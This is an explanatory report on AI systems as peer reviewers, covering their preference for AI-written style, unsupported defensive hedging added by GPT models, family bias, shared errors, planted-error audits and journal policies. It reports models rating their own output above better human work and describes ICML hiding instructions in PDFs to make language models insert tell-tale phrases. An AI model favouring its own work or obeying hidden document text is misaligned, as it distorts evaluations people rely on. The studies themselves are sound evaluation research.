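*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, July 2026) is a study of research proposals with several AI authors and several AI reviewers. It used eight projects devised by experts. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc in the field wrote a one-page plan, and so did ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. All four used the same template and were given the same title, background and goal. The team had ChatGPT correct the spelling and grammar of the human plans so that small mistakes wouldn't give them away.

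Four senior physicists and two newer models then scored the 32 anonymous proposals from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resource planning, and feasibility.

| Author | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Human | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

The physicists rated the AI proposals 3.51 on average, almost exactly the same as the human ones. Both AI reviewers rated the AI proposals about 0.9 points higher than the human ones and preferred them in all eight projects.

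Leniency doesn't fit the scores. The AI reviewers scored the human proposals almost the same as the physicists did, and gave higher scores than the physicists only to the AI proposals. They also ranked ChatGPT's proposals first, while the physicists ranked them last.

The gap was largest for clarity and resource planning, at 1.1 to 1.2 points, and about half that for methods and feasibility. This suggests that the AI reviewers responded more to presentation than to scientific judgement. But the scoring guide asked for coherent phases and precise lists of datasets, software and computing needs, which the AI authors supplied in abundance. The AI reviewers may have applied the guide literally, while the physicists may have given less credit for long lists that included irrelevant tools.

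Both AI reviewers correctly identified every proposal as human- or AI-written. The physicists correctly identified 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. Asking a model to score the proposals before asking who wrote them made no real difference to the gap. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised only 67% of the AI proposals and favoured them by about half a point. This is consistent with a link between recognising AI text and favouring it, though a single weaker model is weak evidence.

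The study covered only eight projects, and a one-page plan contains no results to check. The physicists were also members of the research team and often disagreed with one another. Still, the study provides the clearest evidence of a preference for AI style, because the human ratings of the two groups were equal to begin with.

### Cautious wording that AI reviewers reward

AI reviewers reward caution. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how models revise papers with reviewers in mind. Recent GPT models often add qualifications that nothing in the source material supports, such as a remark that the results don't establish some further conclusion. The team calls this defensive writing.

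One experiment used 77 paragraphs from papers that predate ChatGPT. Three GPT models and Claude Opus 5.5 revised the paragraphs to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the results out of ten. Grok 4.7 then deleted only the unsupported qualifications. The overall score fell by 0.82 points on average, and the score for soundness fell by 1.12.

Neither reviewer was a GPT model, so most of these pairs did not share a model family. The reviewers favoured a habit that is strongest in GPT writing and mostly absent from their own families' writing. In a study with only GPT authors and GPT reviewers, the same preference would look like a bias towards their own family.

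It is less clear whether the reward is a mistake. Deleting the qualifications also shortened the paragraphs, and the score fell further when more text was deleted. Some of the caution was also justified. Two PhD students checked 60 of the added qualifications against the full papers and agreed that 16 were warranted, 36 redundant and 3 wrong. But four other PhD students, who read GPT-6 Astra's revisions without knowing their source, rated them 5.05 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 5.75 for versions the same model had only polished.

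### AI text and a declared AI author

Preferring AI writing is different from preferring AI authors. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing only what a paper said about its authorship. ICLR requires every submission for 2027 to include a statement on the use of AI. The team took 150 of these submissions and replaced the statement with others, ranging from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI. Three Gemini models, two Claude models and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, wrote or scored 23,652 reviews.

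Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's rating. When the disclosure said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, some reviewers gave lower ratings, by up to 0.48 points on the ten-point scale. When it said that AI had done everything, every reviewer gave a lower rating, by 0.2 to 4.1 points.

If AI reviewers favoured authors for being AI, declaring an AI author should have raised the rating. The favour in the physics study therefore probably came from the text, which those reviewers saw without any statement of authorship. A paper that declares its AI authorship could gain points for its style but lose points for the declaration, so a test that hides authorship may overstate the advantage such a paper would have at a real conference.

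### Evidence on the shared family

Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour their own family's chatbot answers. The physics proposals allow a similar test for research writing, because both ChatGPT and Claude acted as author and reviewer. A simple measure is

family effect = average score when author and reviewer share a family − average score when they don't

To measure the family effect, we can compare the average score the reviewers gave their own family with the average they gave the other family. Each author and each reviewer appears once in both averages, so one author's better writing or one reviewer's leniency cancels out. ChatGPT gave its own family 4.66 and Claude gave its own 4.25, an average of 4.46. Claude gave ChatGPT 4.63 and ChatGPT gave Claude 4.16, an average of 4.40. The family effect is only 0.06 points, compared with the 0.9 points that both reviewers added for AI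 writing in general.

Liu and colleagues also found no sign that the AI reviewers preferred models from their own company. They noted that both reviewers rated ChatGPT's proposals highest. But with eight projects, the 0.06-point estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points. A family effect as large as the style effect is very unlikely, but a smaller one could still change the result in a borderline case.

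*LLM-REVal gives weaker evidence in the same direction. DeepSeek models wrote all of its AI papers, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro favoured them by 0.17 points, about half as much as GPT-5.5 did. The evidence is weaker because no other model family wrote papers for comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro might favour AI writing in general less than GPT-5.5 does, which could hide some favour towards its own family.

Other results are easier to read as favour towards a reviewer's own model family. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that AI rewording of human papers raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of ten, and that GPT reviewers' scores tended to rise more than Claude's. GPT models did all the rewording, so the GPT reviewers may have favoured their own family's style. They may also react more strongly to any rewording, and only a comparison with papers reworded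 by Claude could separate the two explanations.

The newest models still appear to overrate their own work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models that tried tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work, so quality doesn't explain the preference. But a model that chooses its own output over a person's might choose another model's output just as readily.

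Leysen and colleagues also tested whether naming a model family affects the rating when the text stays the same. Some versions of the statement named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the agent that had run the experiments. The table shows how each reviewer's rating differed from its rating with a statement of no AI use, when the team asked for a rating without a written review.

| Reviewer | Agent named ChatGPT | Agent named Claude | Agent named Gemini |
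|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.27 | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.11 |

Haiku and Flash each penalised their own family least, as a shared-family bias would predict. But Pro, the larger Gemini model, penalised Claude least, and so did Flash when it wrote a full review first. By the measure used for the physics proposals, the family effect is about 0.09 points on a ten-point scale for Haiku and Flash, and 0.02 for Haiku and Pro. The name of a model family seems to have little effect on reviewers' scores. A family's prose might still affect them, but this experiment didn't vary the prose.

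### An experiment that would decide it

For AI-written research, a taste for AI style currently has better support than a family effect. But the best test of both used one-page proposals, and the largest study of papers didn't know which models were involved. A better experiment would cross every family of author with every family of reviewer and fix the quality of the science in advance:

1. Researchers collect finished studies of varying quality, with their code and results.
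2. Independent experts rerun the code and rate each study before anyone writes it up.
3. GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models each write a paper about every study, and so does a person. The experts check that each paper reports the results accurately.
4. A reviewer from each of the four AI families scores every paper without knowing who wrote it.

All five papers about a study describe the same experiments, so differences between their scores can't come from the quality of the science. The family effect is again the average score when the writer and reviewer belong to the same model family minus the average when they belong to different ones. The style effect is the average score for papers by other AI families minus the average for papers by people. If the AI reviewers were lenient, the gap between their scores for human-written papers and the experts' ratings would grow as the studies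 got worse.

The experiment wouldn't have to be large. If scores vary by about 0.8 points for reasons unrelated to family, about 42 studies would be enough to detect a family effect of 0.2 points four times out of five. The four AI families would each write one paper per study, for 168 papers, and each review all of them, for 672 reviews. The reviews would cost about $40 at the average of 5.8 cents each that Leysen and colleagues paid. Nearly all of the expense would be for the experts and the human writers.

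This design would not test for mistakes that an author and a reviewer from the same family share. To test for those, each AI family would also have to run some of the studies, and the other families would write them up. If a Claude reviewer missed an error in an experiment that Claude had designed and GPT had written up, a preference for Claude's prose could not explain it.

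## Do mixed panels, checks of code and data, and human reviewers correct the bias?

Each remedy works on a different kind of error. A panel of models from several developers reduces the effect of any one model's biases but doesn't remove the biases they share. Running code or reading the cited papers can expose a false claim however well the paper is written, but it can't show whether the work is important. People can judge importance better, although many human reviewers now use language models themselves.

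### Mixed panels

In the earlier selection example, five reviewers with independent tastes picked better papers than five from one family. Real models from different families may not be independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this for factual mistakes in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They gave true and false claims to 15 models from five families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and compared the models in pairs. For each pair they measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accepted. If one model in the pair reviewed the other's work, it would not catch these mistakes.

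False agreement depends on how often each model is wrong and how closely their errors match:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors were unrelated, ρ would be 0 and only p₁p₂ would remain.

With one way of reading the models' verdicts, ρ averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Suppose a conference has one reviewer that accepts 20% of false claims and wants to add another. The formula gives these results:

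| Second reviewer | False claims it accepts | ρ | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |

Using models from different families helps about as much as a modest gain in accuracy. In the experiment itself, the benefit was even smaller. By one method, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. By another, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Two of the families had only one model each, both less accurate than average, which made the cross-family pairs look worse. Without those two families, false agreement was still about one point lower across families by the first method, but no lower by the second. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered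 far more than whether they shared a family.

These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that the team trained to read a verdict from a model's internal activity. The models' own yes-or-no answers had more false agreement, about 13% compared with 9% for the probes, but the team didn't use those answers to compare model families. Judging a single claim is also much simpler than reviewing a paper.

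Gorbett and colleagues also show that some shared errors can be found without an answer key by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they must share a mistake. After the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the models' false agreement, depending on the dataset. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

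A different design doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities instead of text. The judges applied the same written criteria to essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and chatbot replies that people had already rated. Where Jev was most confident but wrong, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would have matched 50.3% of the time. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three developers made the same errors too.

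The team then simulated a system that sent a decision model's least certain cases to a language model. Even with the best possible cut-off, which they could find only with the human ratings, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. It did save money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much.

Some of these apparent errors may be differences in how people and models use a rating scale. In six of the seven sets of work with graded ratings, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than people did. A conference could correct a constant difference by comparing AI and human scores, but a bias in favour of only some papers would be harder to correct. For example, ChatGPT and Claude each rated AI-written physics proposals about 0.9 points above human-written ones, and averaging their scores would leave that gap in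 place.

A mixed panel is most useful against biases that its members don't share, such as one model's tendency to give unusually high scores. It would also reduce any bias towards a single model family, though the evidence on research writing suggests that this bias is small.

### Planting errors in real papers

Checking against evidence can work even when all the reviewers share the same preferences. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how well AI reviewers catch definite mistakes. They took 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers, all posted after the training cutoffs of the models they used. They made one clean copy and three faulty copies of each paper.

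Every faulty copy had up to four planted errors, one of each type. Across the three copies, each type appeared once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors in total. These are some of the changes:

| Type | Subtle example | Blatant example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A figure from a cited paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | An upper limit becomes a lower limit |
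| Number | 0.34 becomes 0.35 in the abstract | 14 galaxies become 140 in the abstract |
| Mathematics | A sum starts at 0 instead of 1 | A similar-looking but wrong formula replaces a standard one |
| General | "Affect" replaces "effect" | The abstract contradicts the results |

The team tested twelve reviewer systems. Six were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each tested with a one-sentence request for a review and, separately, with instructions of almost 6,000 words. Two more used the same prompts in Claude Code, which could run programs and fetch papers. The team's own system, Skepthical, combines models from three developers and has separate modules for citations, numbers, mathematics and general problems. The other three were public reviewers, including the Stanford Agentic Reviewer.

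The table gives the share of planted errors that each system found. The false alarm rate is the share of a system's criticisms of clean copies that were clearly wrong, according to AI judges helped by mechanical checks.

| Reviewer | Prompt | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False alarms, astrophysics | False alarms, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
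| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code | Detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
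| Skepthical | Its own | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5's error detection rate was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in both fields. Detailed instructions roughly halved the gap between the best and worst models. A panel chosen only for its variety of developers could therefore include a reviewer that misses most errors.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the first 15 pages, found 40.7% of the errors in astrophysics, the only field in which the team tested it. Two small open models trained on reviews or error detection found less than 3% in either field. The best systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors.

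A shorter list of things to check gave most of the benefit of the detailed prompt. With 471 words of instructions, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, rates statistically no different from Skepthical's. But its false alarm rates rose to 17.1% and 21.4%. The stronger systems were least reliable when they criticized mathematics. The judges considered 30% of these criticisms false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms.

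### When running code and reading sources helped

Claude Code uses the same model as Claude Opus 4.7 but adds tools, so comparing the two under the detailed prompt shows the effect of the tools. In astrophysics, Claude Code found 91.1% of the numerical errors, compared with 79.1% for Opus 4.7, and 71.4% of the mathematical errors, compared with 55.0%. It wrote short programs to recalculate numbers in the papers. In machine learning, where the papers had fewer equations and numbers to check, the tools made no significant difference.

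Claude Code had tools, but with the one-sentence prompt it wrote no programs to check the astrophysics papers and found fewer errors than the same model did in response to a single request.

It also never fetched a cited paper in the astrophysics test, although it could have. Skepthical has to download cited papers and compare them with selected claims. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning it found 53.3%, slightly less than Claude Code's 60.0%. Models seem to have learned the machine learning literature better, and more of the errors planted in that test were obvious to anyone familiar with the field. Skepthical's main weakness was choosing which claims to check. It often missed a citation error because it had not selected the altered claim.

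Skepthical and Claude Code found largely different errors. In astrophysics, the correlation between their successes was about 0.04 for both citations and numbers. Using both would have caught about 60% of the citation errors. Different checking methods may therefore add more variety than models from different developers do. However, this estimate rests on 45 errors, and Skepthical and Claude Code differ in their models as well as their methods. Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper and took about 24 minutes, while a single model with the detailed prompt cost $0.55 and took about two minutes.

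A human check supports the detection figures but covers only one paper. One team member, who didn't know the AI judges' decisions, agreed with them in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the AI judges had credited a reviewer with finding an error that the team member thought it had missed. Nobody checked the false alarms in this way, and the AI judges agreed with each other much less often about those.

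A larger limitation is that the planted errors contradicted something in the paper, its references or established knowledge. An invented result can appear consistently in the abstract, text and tables, so recalculating the printed numbers won't expose it. Detecting it requires the original code or data, which the ResearchArena reviewers had and these reviewers didn't.

Occasionally the problem is visible in the manuscript itself. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and 10 papers on arXiv that contained blanks or notes about placeholder results. One included a note that all its values were simulated and should be replaced with real outputs. Shah doesn't claim that AI wrote these papers or that anyone meant to deceive.

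### A test for favouritism among the judges

Zubeldia and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether a review had found each planted error. A judge might have been more likely to credit reviews from its own model family, so the team tested for this on the eight systems that used only one family, each of which had one judge from its own family and two from others.

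The judges showed no sign of favouring their own model family. On average, the judge from a reviewer's own family credited it with finding slightly fewer errors than the other two judges did, by 1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning.

The team also looked at split votes, in which one judge disagreed with the other two. If family made no difference, the same-family judge would be the lone dissenter a third of the time. It dissented alone in 25.2% of the 107 split votes in astrophysics and 23.2% of the 108 in machine learning.

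Those totals don't rule out favouritism by themselves, because it could raise or lower them. A biased judge would seldom dissent when the other two credited its family's review with finding an error, but would often dissent when they didn't. However, when the majority decided that a review had missed an error, the same-family judge was the lone dissenter only 16.9% of the time in astrophysics and 24.3% in machine learning, both below a third.

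The team concludes that the judges did not favour their own model family by enough to inflate any detection rate. They note that the test can't detect a preference that all three judges share. The task also required little taste, because the judges only had to look in the review for errors from a list of planted ones. A model could do this fairly and still overrate a paper written by its own family. The result suggests that AI judges are safer to use for narrow factual questions than for overall scores.

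### Checks during writing

An end-to-end system can also check a paper before submission. In *Spark-to-Paper*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe instructions and programs that let Claude Code turn an idea into a paper for about $8. They planted 36 unsupported claims in the source material and measured how many the system caught as they added checks.

| Configuration | Planted claims caught | Extra cost per paper |
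|---|---|---|
| One draft, no checks | 5 (14%) | None |
| With gates | 25 (69%) | $5.30 |
| With gates and self-review | 29 (81%) | $0.60 more |
| With gates, self-review and adversarial review | 33 (92%) | $1.60 more |

The gates stop a paper from moving to the next stage until it passes checks, for example that its citations are valid and its numbers come from real data. In the adversarial review, several separate passes look for faults in areas such as theory and experimental design. Each criticism must quote the passage it concerns, and the system discards any it can refute.

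Adversarial review caught four more planted claims, but much of that gain could be due to chance. Human raters judged 42 of 57 criticisms (74%) to be valid, so about one in four would have led the system to change something that wasn't wrong. The gates were the most expensive addition but caught 20 more claims, five times the gain from either kind of review.

Claude models did both the writing and the reviewing, and the system still caught most of the planted claims. Mistakes that Claude makes unprompted may be harder for it to catch than planted ones.

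### The ICML 2026 experiment

Human reviewers could correct a bias that every model shares, but only if they form their own judgements. In 2026, ICML tested two policies on AI use in reviewing. One banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to assess the paper or draft the review.

Authors could insist on the ban on AI help. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors didn't, the organisers randomly assigned a tenth to the ban and compared them with the rest, whose reviewers could be under either policy. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, the conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews were about 7% longer where the conference allowed AI help, and area chairs rated them very slightly better, partly because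 they were longer.

The organisers also assigned some reviewers to a policy at random. On 940 papers with at least one of these reviewers under each policy, the scores differed by 0.002 points on average (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

These results show the effect of the policies, not of AI use, because many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model. Among those allowed limited use, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use. The survey was voluntary and excluded people the conference had already caught breaking the ban, so the true figures could be higher.

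The size of the effect that the experiment can rule out depends on how much the policies changed AI use. In the survey, the share of reviewers using AI differed by 69 percentage points between the two groups. Dividing the upper limit of 0.071 by 0.69 suggests that AI use raised a score by at most about 0.1 points. But Pangram, a program that detects AI text, classified 48.2% of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% for the other group. If only that 13-point difference affected scores, AI could have raised the affected scores by more than half a point without the experiment detecting it.

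The experiment also didn't compare AI-written papers with human-written ones, so it can't show whether a ban reduces any bias in favour of AI authors. Both policies prohibited asking a model to judge a paper, the use that would be most likely to introduce such a bias.

ICML tried to enforce the ban by hiding text in each PDF that instructed language models to include two unusual phrases in their answers. About 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained both phrases. The conference rejected 497 submissions by 398 reviewers it caught this way. This method finds reviewers who copy a model's output into a review, but not those who read an AI summary and write the review themselves.

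Human review is therefore not fully independent of AI. If 22.5% of reviewers use a language model despite a ban, a paper with four reviewers has about a 64% chance that at least one of them uses one. About three quarters of the human reviews of FARS papers also involved a language model. Using a model to polish a review may leave the reviewer's judgement unchanged, but reading a model's summary of the paper can pass on its misreading or emphasis. Two reviewers who read summaries by the same model could make the same mistake.

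Human reviewers still add variety. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that they repeat one another far less than AI reviewers do. But human reviewers can miss invented results when they rely on the manuscript, as they did in *MLReplicate*.

### Asking authors about their papers

In August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), took ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to talk about the work. TMLR reports that most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about it.

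A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), gives the numbers. One author withdrew, one was too busy and one missed the meeting. Of the seven papers whose authors did talk to Shah:

- the authors of three couldn't answer basic questions, such as where the paper supported a claim in its abstract
- the authors of three could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details
- the author of one answered everything, but Shah found a major error in a main conclusion, which the author then admitted

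The journal rejected all ten papers and invited only the author who had answered every question to submit a corrected version. That case shows that interviews can miss errors, since an author can understand a paper well and still be wrong. Two authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers, which Pangram classified as entirely AI-generated.

The papers were already heading for rejection, and Shah chose them informally, so the results don't represent TMLR's submissions in general. The trial took 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, even though Shah used a language model to help understand them.

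Shah and colleagues have since built an automated version called greCAPTCHA, which writes questions about a paper for its author to answer under supervision. In a test, 31 researchers each answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. A score for someone's own paper was higher than a score for an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper from start to finish beforehand, but scored 1.3 on it and 51 on their own. The error rate was still at least about 20%, so roughly one genuine author in five might fail. Participants also worried that the test could disadvantage disabled researchers and people who don't speak English as a first language.

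### Rules for late 2026 and 2027

TMLR's editors announce in *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) that they will use greCAPTCHA from January 2027. Some authors will have to be interviewed before their paper can go to full review. The table lists this alongside other recent rules.

| Venue | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | A one-year ban for all authors of a paper with clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references | Announced May 2026 |
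| NeurIPS, position papers | People must do the substantial writing, with AI only for polishing and similar help | 2026 |
| TMLR | A yearly limit on submissions, set at two for someone who submits only single-author papers | July 2026 |
| TMLR | One AI review of each paper alongside the human ones, covering only soundness | Announced July 2026 |
| TMLR | Automated interviews with some authors before full review | January 2027 |

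TMLR's AI review assesses whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, but doesn't recommend whether to accept the paper. The AI therefore doesn't have to judge novelty and importance, where human reviewers have found it weakest. This approach doesn't solve the problem of invented data, because none of the rules in the table requires anyone to rerun a paper's code or compare its results with the original files.

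Rules about who wrote a paper are also hard to enforce. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified 273 of the 971 position papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 as entirely AI-written. But when the organisers changed how much text the detector examined at a time, the share of papers with an AI score of at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

From 2027, TMLR will also expect more ambitious work. If a few generic prompts to an AI agent could produce a paper's research, the editors will treat it as a class project and reject it. This rule would exclude much of what end-to-end systems can produce cheaply, even if every result is correct, and the standard will rise as those systems improve. Editors will have to judge whether an agent could have done the work with a few prompts, which they can't learn from the paper's code or data.
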